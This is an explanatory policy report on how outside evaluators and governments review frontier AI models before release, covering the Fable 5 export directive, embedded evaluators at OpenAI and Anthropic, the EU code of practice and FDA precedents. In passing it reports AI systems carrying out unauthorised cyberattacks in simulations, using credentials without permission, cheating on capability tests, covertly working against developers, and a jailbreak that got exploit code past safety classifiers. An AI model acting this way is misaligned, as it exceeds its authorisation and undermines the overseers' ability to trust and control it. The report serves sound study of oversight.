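OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version, the models' unedited reasoning and answers to a questionnaire. METR's post lists this access but not how long OpenAI allowed for the tests. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post. The two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR reports that it changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information.

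METR warned that the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. Years earlier, in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said it had never meant to claim that it audited anyone. A release announcement that cites "independent testing by METR" can easily suggest more assurance than METR would claim.

### The UK institute and GPT-6 Astra

On 28 September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains in simulations. The institute had tested a pre-release version, but the model was already public when the report came out. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release on 3 September, along with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions.

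The institute's report therefore came 25 days too late to influence the launch. OpenAI may have received the results earlier and adjusted its safeguards, but the results did not stop the release. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a caveat to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures in its alignment tests did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings.

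| Case | What the evaluator tested | How the findings became public | Power over the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, Claude Opus 4 | An early snapshot | Anthropic printed Apollo's summary and advice | Advice only |
| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol | The final model and a "railfree" version | METR published them with OpenAI's approval | None |
| AISI, GPT-6 Astra | A version from before the release | AISI published them after the launch | None; the institute is not a regulator |

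### Embedded evaluators

Tests just before a launch leave little time to investigate a bad result. Embedded evaluators could notice a problem months earlier, while the company is still training the model. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes the September essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that began this effort. Amodei proposed that embedded evaluators report incidents, help assess both finished models and the training process, and check whether companies keep their safety commitments. He compared them to the supervisors some bank regulators station inside banks.

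Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to its models as its own risk assessment teams have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask for redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and details of a model's architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR can tell readers what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

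METR is so far the only evaluator with these rights. UA.News describes three tiers of evaluators. Those in the middle tier see less but can still publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. If a SecureBio review is unpublished, SecureBio may have found nothing interesting or Anthropic may have refused permission.

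OpenAI's arrangements, which began in November 2026, are narrower:

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; agreed models and claims only |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; narrower than METR had proposed |
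| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's terms with OpenAI show how a company can protect an evaluator's conclusions while controlling much of the evidence. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. Under a restriction Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

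That last right is valuable because readers who know what an evaluator could not check can weigh its findings properly. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right an essential part of the agreement. But it only helps with gaps that Apollo knows about, and an employee whom OpenAI has not approved might know of a problem that Apollo would not think to ask about.

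Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes this objection from Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale. She also notes that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, which would show what staff are worried about. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no settled standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

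OpenAI's staff may also hesitate to talk. Before signing the agreements, the company dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. OpenAI disputes this. Either way, employees who hear both accounts have a reason to keep quiet, so evaluators will learn less from interviews than the written terms suggest.

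Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the first task in Amodei's proposal. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents and gave the Hugging Face attack as its example. California's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit that the attack was one of 80 incidents involving a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

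As reported, none of these arrangements lets an evaluator stop a release. OpenAI's first assessments concern training and internal use, so their findings may not arrive in time for any particular launch. At the pace OpenAI had planned for its Astra models, it could release several during Apollo's four-month assessment. Evaluators would have more influence if the company had to show them each release candidate and wait a few days for their comments. A planned second assessment by Transluce would address release decisions more directly, because it would cover how test results inform them.

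### The White House accord and state laws

Six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026. The accord encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva. It is voluntary, so an auditor's adverse finding has no legal effect on a release. The accord did not specify who would pay the auditors, what access they would have or whom they would report to.

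OpenAI says its four embedded assessments are part of how it is fulfilling the accord. This may be a reasonable reading of a loosely worded promise, but it means a company can choose an assessor, agree to a six-week study of one topic, and count the study towards its commitment to independent auditing.

California law puts firmer duties on developers, though most are duties to disclose. SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results of those assessments, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer can release a model after an adverse finding if its own framework permits this. If a developer promised in its framework to withhold any model that an outside evaluator had rejected,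 breaking that promise could violate the law, but few companies are likely to make such a promise voluntarily.

Two other California bills, introduced in 2025, concern the evaluators. SB 813 proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would help a developer defend itself against some injury lawsuits. Under that version, a developer whose model failed certification could still release it, but without the legal advantage. Losing that advantage could matter a good deal to a company with many customers, which would also give the company a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier. AB 1405 would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency and give the public a way to report their misconduct. It leaves the consequences of a bad audit to other laws.

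The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency bills that Anthropic supported. Amodei now thinks transparency isn't enough and wants a government agency with the power to block models.

| Arrangement | Effect of an adverse outside finding |
|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR can publish it; the release can go ahead |
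| Assessors at OpenAI | They can publish within agreed limits; the release can go ahead |
| White House accord | No legal effect |
| California's SB 53 | The developer must disclose a summary of its assessments and their results |
| California's SB 813, as introduced | The developer would lose certification and a legal advantage |
| California's AB 1405 | None on the release; the bill regulates auditors |
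| Illinois's SB 315 | Disclosure, on The Decoder's description |

### When the company chooses its evaluators

A company that can choose its evaluators can affect the result without pressuring any of them. Suppose 1 model in 20 is unsafe. One evaluator has the detection rate of 0.8 and false-alarm rate of 0.1 used earlier, and a more lenient one has rates of 0.4 and 0.05. Approval by the first evaluator lowers the chance that a model is unsafe from 5% to about 1.2%, while approval by the lenient one lowers it only to 3.2%.

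In this example, a block from either evaluator raises the chance that the model is dangerous to about 30%, because the lenient evaluator blocks half as many unsafe models as the other but also half as many safe ones. A company therefore has no good reason to dismiss an objection because it comes from an evaluator who usually approves. The public should be more sceptical of a favourable review than of an unfavourable one when the company chose the evaluator.

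The question an evaluator is given can matter more than who the evaluator is. OpenAI's four assessors include well-regarded groups, and Mowshowitz thinks the choices were good. But even a strict evaluator who examines only one training run can't discover that the company ignored its own rules elsewhere.

Money and personal ties also complicate the choice of evaluator. Anthropic wants evaluators to be expert and independent, which includes owning no shares in the company they evaluate. SE Gyges argues that METR is less independent than the law would require an accountant to be. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. However, few people know how to evaluate frontier models, and many of them know each other. A rule that excluded everyone with such ties might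 leave only evaluators without the skill to find problems.

Companies could make selection less of a problem by publicly listing each outside review when it begins, along with the evaluator, the question and the model snapshot. Readers would then notice when a review never led to a report, and could see whether a company had stopped working with an evaluator soon after an unwelcome finding. Publishing the list would take very little effort and wouldn't require the company to reveal anything about its models.

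### Whether outsiders should have a veto

The Claude Opus 4 case is one of the better arguments for an outside veto. Apollo found a serious fault, and the company that wanted to sell the model then decided whether it had fixed the fault. If the release had required Apollo's approval, Anthropic would have had to bring Apollo back to test the final version. An outsider's career also depends less on the launch than an employee's does, at least if the company is not the outsider's main source of income.

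GPT-5.6 Sol shows why it is difficult to give an outside evaluator a veto. Suppose METR could have vetoed any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. Sol would have passed under METR's standard scoring and failed under either alternative. The release decision would have depended on a technical choice about how to count cheating, and OpenAI's lawyers would have had good reason to dispute that choice. A veto needs a test that gives roughly the same result under any reasonable scoring, or a rule agreed in advance for cases where the results differ.

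A veto could also reduce what evaluators learn. OpenAI voluntarily shared incidents with METR that reflected badly on its model. It might share fewer with an evaluator that could use them to stop a launch. METR saw value in trying out evaluations without the "additional friction" of a formal oversight relationship. A veto granted by the company would also depend on the contract behind it. SE Gyges notes that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, so an evaluator that used its veto might lose it before the next release.

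Making the veto public and legally binding would solve that last problem. Amodei called for this in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. As The Decoder summarises his proposal, qualified third parties would have to test models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. A government agency could then block or withdraw a model whose risk was unacceptable, much as aviation authorities can ground an aircraft. Leaving the decision to an agency is probably better than giving nonprofits a veto, since the agency would answer to the public and the testers could report uncertain results without having to turn each one into a yes or no.

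Until such an agency exists, companies could adopt a weaker rule that would still have helped with Claude Opus 4. If an outside evaluator advised against deploying a snapshot, the company would have to let the same evaluator repeat the tests behind that advice on the release candidate and publish the results before launch. The company could still release the model over a second objection, but would have to explain why publicly. The evaluator would need a fixed deadline so that slow testing couldn't delay the release, and the company would have to provide access early enough for the evaluator to meet it.

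## When a government reviewer and the developer disagree

On 10 June 2026 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, proposed that a US government agency should be able to block unsafe models. Two days later the government restricted two of Anthropic's models, using a power Congress had created to control exports. Later that month it held back the release of an OpenAI model without a formal order. In both cases the company and the government eventually agreed on a release, but the public learned little about how they reached agreement.

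### The Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5 has classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests, and the safety of the public release depended mostly on how well those classifiers worked.

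On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model, even those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Officials had described a possible "jailbreak", a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, but only verbally. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that Amazon researchers had found a way to make the model identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's first statement had mentioned only the vulnerabilities.

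Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. Several weaker models it tested could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried on the exploit, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same code. Anthropic argued that if a flaw like this justified a recall, no frontier developer could release any model, because every safeguard in the industry had similar gaps.

If Anthropic's comparisons are right, an attacker gained nothing from the jailbreak that other models didn't already offer, so a reviewer who asks how much harm it makes possible will find very little. But Anthropic ran the comparisons itself, and they don't show how far to trust the safeguards around a model as capable as Mythos. A reviewer could reasonably ask that too, and would have more reason to worry, because the classifiers let through something they were supposed to block even after thousands of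 hours of testing. Anthropic replies that it had set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and that the jailbreak got only requests of that kind through.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon on a new classifier. It blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5 came back first, despite having fewer safeguards, because the government could approve its users individually.

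Anthropic also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI's view is hard to reconcile with the official explanation of the directive. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told Congress the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks". When lawmakers asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was CAISI's job. CAISI may have formed its favourable view only after the directive, or senior officials may have applied a stricter standard than the testers did, but the department hasn't explained which.

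### The legal power behind the directive

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order, an "is informed" letter, which requires a single company to get a licence to export something. Ordinary licence applications go to the State, Defense and Energy departments for review. Kessler told Congress that "is informed" letters don't need those departments' formal approval and that this one had no interagency review. The Commerce Department could therefore withdraw a model used around the world without asking the other departments.

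The department relied on two legal provisions. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other requires a licence when an export might reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person in the world.

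It is also unclear whether a person who sends a question to a model has received an export. Mayer Brown points to three of the bureau's advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law didn't cover it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers what may be the government's best reply, that users could ask a model millions of questions and train a rival on the answers, so access could eventually reveal the technology. This argument probably wouldn't succeed, according to the essay, because the export rules let companies share a program's finished code with foreigners in the United States even though a skilled engineer could reverse-engineer it.

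A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may have little reason to settle the question.

The choice of law also determined which restrictions the government could impose. Export rules concern who receives a technology, so the directive covered foreigners but not an American criminal using the jailbreak. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones, so the directive led to a complete shutdown. A law written for AI safety could have let the government address the problem directly, for example by requiring Anthropic to block the jailbreak by a certain date.

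### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the administration wanted a limited launch for GPT-5.6. OpenAI complied the next day and offered the model only to a small group of partners. The government's concern was again cybersecurity. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the series' three models, had improved in cybersecurity and biology, but said the model also had the company's strongest safeguards yet.

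OpenAI objected to the process more than to the delay. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the process was "not our preferred long term model". The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that the company publicly called the limited launch a "short-term step" and said such government access should not become the long-term default.

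Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the first customers. Reuters reported that OpenAI had shared the partners' details with the authorities, which would only keep the government informed. Fortune (2026) reported that the government had to clear customers before they could use the model, which would give it a veto over each one.

Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, reported on 8 July that OpenAI would release the series the next day. The public launch therefore came 13 days after the limited one, while Anthropic's customers had been without Fable 5 for 19 days. The larger difference was that OpenAI's customers waited for a new model, while Anthropic's lost one that some had already built into their work.

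| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Government's decision | Require a licence for all foreign users | Ask for a limited launch and further testing |
| Who made it | The Commerce Secretary, without an interagency review | The administration; reports don't name one official |
| Legal power | Export controls, now disputed in court | None reported; OpenAI agreed to a request |
| Standard for release | Not published | Not published |
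| Main public account | Anthropic's posts and a leaked letter | OpenAI's announcements and press reports |

OpenAI could in theory have refused, but the request was closer to a veto than to advice. It came two weeks after the government had shut down the best model from OpenAI's main competitor. In July, Kessler told Congress that companies knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't cooperate.

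Critics objected mainly to the secrecy. CSET's *How did the government decide OpenAI's frontier model was safe to release?* (2026) summarised a TechCrunch article of 9 July on the lack of transparency about how the government had assessed both models. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described a behind-the-scenes scramble that some experts thought unnecessary. In Congress, Representative Gregory Meeks complained that major policies increasingly took the form of private letters to individual companies.

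OpenAI also asked for a "repeatable process for future model releases", and Anthropic asked for legal rules that applied equally to every frontier developer. Both companies had an obvious interest in predictable launch dates, but a consistent process would also benefit the public. People can't tell whether a model met the standard, or whether the government applied it fairly, unless they know what the standard is.

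### The voluntary testing framework

The government had begun to design such a process before either dispute. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, and its official text is the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave several agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary framework with four main steps:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of models' advanced cyber capabilities.
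2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.
4. The developer and the government together choose the partners who get early access.

The order doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. It also doesn't specify what happens if the government's testers conclude that a model is too dangerous. They could give advice, or the Commerce Department could send another letter, but the order doesn't provide for a verdict or set a deadline for one.

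The threshold covers only cyber capabilities. In the invented case, federal testers might well support the cyber team's condition that only vetted customers get access, without examining the alignment team's evidence that the model uses credentials without permission. The company could then truthfully describe the model as government-tested, but a customer could easily think the testing covered more than it did.

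A White House official said in early August that the framework was finished. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the administration would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) adds that the measures used in testing were also secret. The White House had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so the order remained the fullest official description of it.

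Some of this secrecy is sensible. If the government published its cyber tests, developers could train models to pass them, and attackers could learn which abilities worried officials most. But it could keep the tests secret and still publish the procedure, including who gives the verdict, how soon, and how a developer can challenge it. *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed similar open questions shortly before the framework was finished, including whether the framework was truly voluntary.

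Later announcements concerned other kinds of oversight. The White House accord of 29 September commits companies to internal controls, internal checks, outside auditors and a board committee, none of which is a government test. In October, Trump created an interagency "Super Intelligence Force" to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Its report is therefore due in early 2027. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the group first met at the end of October and that its tasks include considering how existing liability laws apply to AI companies.

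### CAISI's position

CAISI is the closest American counterpart to the UK's AI Security Institute. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. In May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its existing ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers often give it versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards.

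CAISI has more technical experience than power. No law makes it permanent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, calls it a "bit player" and considers its British counterpart far larger and more powerful. Under the June order, the NSA's director decides which models to cover, and CAISI's parent agency has only a consulting role.

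Government testers don't depend on a developer's money, but they can have other conflicts of interest. Tom's Hardware reports that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026, after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. CAISI's new director also left after four days, reportedly because White House officials were concerned about his past ties to Anthropic. These events don't show that politics influenced the Fable 5 directive three months later. But the government never published its technical reasons, so outsiders can't rule that out, which harms the government's credibility even if the decision was sound.

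### An evaluator that cannot block

OpenAI published a proposal for mandatory testing on the day of the executive order. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, reviews each provision. Under the proposal, CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release and could recommend changes, but the developer would still decide whether to release the model. The developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

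OpenAI's reasons have merit. If a single agency could stop any release, it could abuse that power or delay useful products by working slowly. A deadline also protects small developers, who may not be able to afford months of waiting.

Khan argues that the mandatory evaluation would be close to advisory in practice. A developer that ignored an adverse finding would risk embarrassment and might later have to pay for any harm, but neither would undo a catastrophe. The deadline makes this worse because CAISI is most likely to miss it when it has the most models to review.

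Suppose, using invented numbers, that CAISI finishes 70% of its evaluations on time, detects 80% of the dangerous models it evaluates, and persuades developers to hold back half of the models it objects to. It would then prevent the release of 28% of dangerous models (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5).

| Share of dangerous models stopped | Developer can release after a missed deadline | Developer must wait for the result |
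|---|---|---|
| CAISI can only advise | 28% | 40% |
| CAISI can block | 56% | 80% |

With these numbers, the power to block makes more difference than the deadline rule, but if CAISI finished only a third of its evaluations on time, the deadline would matter more. The table leaves out the effects of delay. Under the right-hand column, 30% of safe models would also miss their planned launch dates, and an underfunded agency might delay them for months.

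Khan suggests either funding CAISI well enough to finish reviews on time or giving it a limited extension when it misses the deadline. An extension seems the better default, since a few more weeks would often be enough to finish a review and would hurt a developer much less than an open-ended wait. A draft House bill implied a budget of about $100 million a year for CAISI. Khan thinks the main difficulty would be hiring experts whom AI companies can pay far more.

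Khan also questions whether the government needs to build the system of private assessors that OpenAI proposes. There are only about five frontier developers, so government staff could do the assessments themselves. This might be faster, and it would avoid having developers pay their own assessors. In either case, someone must first define "severe risk", which the proposal does not do.

Anthropic's competing proposal, Amodei's plan for an agency that could block or withdraw models, would put the country in the bottom row of the table. After the June directive, Anthropic repeated its support for such a power, provided the process was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company had just faced a block itself, so its continued support carries some weight, though its conditions would also give it more ways to challenge a block.

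### How the European Union handles the same decision

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 directly covers the most capable general-purpose models. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that describes one way for developers to comply. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed it. A developer that hasn't signed must show by other means that it complies.

The code deals with severe, large-scale harms, which it calls systemic risks. Every signatory must consider at least four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer decides in advance what level of each risk it will accept and must leave a safety margin in case tests are weak or safeguards fail. It can release the model only if it finds each risk and the overall risk acceptable.

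The test of overall risk can catch a model whose separate risks are each acceptable but too high in total. But the code doesn't provide a formula for overall risk, so a company can still meet the requirement with just a short written assurance that the risk is acceptable.

Signatories must normally bring in qualified independent evaluators as well as test the model themselves. They don't need outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe as another that has already gone through the process, or if they searched early enough and still couldn't find anyone qualified. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This is sensible because the lack of an outside review then counts somewhat against release.

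An outside evaluator's objection doesn't block a release under the code. But the developer has to send the Commission's AI Office a report that justifies the release, describes how it made the decision and includes the evaluators' available reports. The office can therefore learn of an objection and compare it with the developer's reasons for going ahead.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to enforce the rules for these models. It can demand documents and require access to a model to evaluate it, either itself or through independent experts. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the developer to add safeguards. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These measures are formally requests, but a developer that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue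 or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission does not routinely approve models before release, so its power is most useful when a developer can still withdraw the model and least useful once the weights are published. Before requesting a measure, it can open a formal dialogue with the developer and make any safeguards the developer offers legally binding. If the Fable 5 dispute had taken place under these rules, Anthropic could have offered its new classifier as a binding commitment, and the Commission might not have needed to take the model off the market.

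Compared with the US, the EU gives developers a written standard and a known authority to deal with. But the developer still judges its own model first, and officials may take months to check that judgment. The US government acted within three days of Fable 5's launch, which would have been valuable if the danger had been as serious as officials feared.

### What a regulator can learn from a split

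A regulator learns the most from a disagreement when both sides have written down which question they answered. In the Fable 5 case, the government and Anthropic could have agreed that the jailbreak worked and that other models could produce the same code. They would then have disagreed only about how serious such a jailbreak is. More testing of Fable 5 would not have settled that question, which needed a general standard.

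Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners began drafting a system for scoring jailbreaks, at Anthropic's initiative. It uses four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different attacks it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. As first published, the proposal doesn't explain how to combine the scores, and the choice can greatly change how serious a jailbreak appears. Suppose each score runs from 1 to 5, and a jailbreak adds nothing beyond existing tools (1) and helps with few attacks (1), but is very easy to use (5) and widely known (5). Its average score is 3, the middle of the scale. Multiplying the scores instead gives 25 out of a possible 625, which looks negligible.

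Multiplying the scores makes more sense here, because a jailbreak that adds nothing to what attackers already have is harmless however easy it is to use. A regulator should still check the first score independently, since the developer has a reason to underestimate it. A government tester with access to several companies' models is better placed to do this than any single developer, because it could run the same technique on all the models, including unreleased ones, and treat similar results alike.

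Regulators could also use disagreements to measure how accurate reviewers are, which almost nobody knows. CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations. For each model, it could record its own verdict, the developer's, and any serious incident over the following year. The record would be more useful for identifying missed dangers than false alarms, because nobody can observe whether an unreleased model would have been safe. Forty models would also be too few to measure how often rare catastrophes occur, but they might be enough to show whether one company's safeguards regularly fail in ways its reviewers hadn't expected.

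If a regulator asks companies for records of internal disagreement and treats every recorded dissent as evidence of wrongdoing, managers will discourage staff from writing any down. The regulator would learn more by asking how the company answered each objection and penalizing only companies that hid objections.

### When two governments disagree

The Fable 5 directive applied to foreigners everywhere, so an American department in effect withdrew the model from Europe and the rest of the world. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped test the model's safeguards before launch, but it had no power to keep the model available in Britain. US organisations were the first to regain access to Mythos 5. At the end of June, Anthropic was still negotiating on behalf of its international partners, even though they too were using the model to defend their systems.

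If the European Commission restricted a model that the US government had approved, the developer could still sell it outside the EU. Each government could block a model in its own territory, and the United States could block American models everywhere if the courts uphold its reading of export law. A developer that wanted to sell the same version worldwide would have to satisfy the strictest government on each kind of risk.

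Two governments can also reach opposite verdicts without contradicting each other. The American framework's threshold concerns cyber capabilities, while the European code also covers manipulation and loss of control. An American approval would therefore not address a European objection that a model exceeds its authorisation. Even when both governments examine cyber risk, European officials may be unable to find out whether the Americans tested for the same attacks or merely set a different limit, because the NSA's tests are classified.

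Governments could handle many of these conflicts by telling each other, in confidence if necessary, which snapshot of the model they tested, what they asked and what would change their verdict. Developers could help by keeping a single list of every government's findings and sending it to all of them, since a company might otherwise show each regulator only the favourable verdicts from the others.

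None of this would help much with a model whose weights are public. If even one government allows a developer to publish them, people in every other country can obtain a copy, whatever their own regulators decide.

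## How medicines regulators and NASA settle split reviews

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Medicines Agency and NASA have dealt with split reviews for decades, and have had to explain many of their decisions in public. The outcome of a single case depends partly on luck, so it is weak evidence about the quality of the procedure. These cases are better judged by whether the decision-maker heard every serious objection, answered it and had the authority to overrule it.

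### One signature at the FDA

When a company applies to sell a new drug in the United States, FDA specialists in medicine, statistics, pharmacology and other disciplines each review the data. FDA's *Equal Voice* (2025), the drug centre's manual, requires the centre to designate one official to make each decision, often the person with authority to sign the approval. The reviewers don't vote, and the official can give more weight to disciplines that are more relevant to the question.

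The official must tell staff the planned decision and how each discipline's input was considered. If the official disagrees with a discipline, they must explain why early enough for its reviewers to raise the matter with more senior officials. The official then writes a memorandum giving their reasons. The centre aims for "alignment", which a manager could easily mistake for agreement. It means that everyone will support the decision, including those who would have decided differently.

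A reviewer who still objects can file a dispute statement, which nobody may alter or remove afterwards. The manager one level above the decision-maker hears the appeal, and the reviewer can keep appealing up to the centre's director and then the commissioner's office. Whoever decides the appeal should also sign the resulting approval or refusal, so a senior official can't overrule a reviewer and leave someone junior to sign. New evidence, including a new analysis of old data, goes back to the original decision-maker.

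For the most serious and urgent disputes, a reviewer can ask for a special panel to advise the director, but only before the director has decided the matter. The reviewer can nominate at least three FDA colleagues, one of whom gets a seat. The process can take up to 50 business days.

The FDA can also consult an advisory committee, which consists mostly of outside experts, meets in public and usually votes. The agency doesn't have to follow the vote.

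### Aducanumab

Aducanumab, sold as Aduhelm, is an antibody that removes amyloid plaque, a protein deposit found in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its maker, Biogen, stopped two large trials in March 2019 after independent monitors concluded the trials were unlikely to succeed. After more data came in, one trial appeared to show that a high dose slowed patients' decline, but the other didn't.

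An FDA advisory committee considered the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab on 6 November 2020. RAPS's *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab* reports that the FDA's statistical reviewer, Tristan Massie, saw no compelling evidence that the drug slowed the disease and called for another study. NeurologyLive's *Aducanumab Approval Not Recommended by FDA Advisory Committee* reports that in the final vote, ten members said the more favourable trial could not serve as the primary evidence of effectiveness, none said it could, and one was uncertain.

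The members had prepared for the meeting with a briefing document that FDA and Biogen staff wrote together. The document didn't adequately represent the different views inside the agency, according to *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (Staff of the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and Energy and Commerce, 2022). The FDA's internal review concluded that a joint document was inappropriate when the agency's offices disagreed so much.

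For nine months the FDA considered the drug under its usual standard, which requires evidence that patients benefit. On 7 April 2021, an internal council of experts responded unfavourably. The agency then turned to accelerated approval, which lets a drug for a serious disease onto the market because it affects something thought to predict a benefit, in this case the plaque. Fierce Biotech's *New FDA papers reveal internal split over Biogen's Aduhelm approval* reports that Sylva Collins, who ran the biostatistics office, argued that the evidence was insufficient for any kind of approval. The FDA's head of cancer medicine supported the switch to accelerated approval. According to the House investigators, the agency spent three weeks reviewing the drug under the new standard. It approved the drug on 7 June.

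The FDA approved the drug on the grounds that removing plaque was likely to help patients, a question its advisory committee had never voted on. Strictly speaking, then, the FDA didn't overrule its advisers, but it didn't call them back to consider the new question either. The new standard may have been defensible, but an agency that changes the question after an unfavorable vote should ask its reviewers again.

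Three committee members resigned. The first label covered everyone with Alzheimer's disease, although Biogen had tested the drug only on people in the early stages. The company later had to ask for a narrower label. Biogen initially charged $56,000 a year for the drug. AJMC (2025) reports that Biogen withdrew it after Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, offered only limited coverage.

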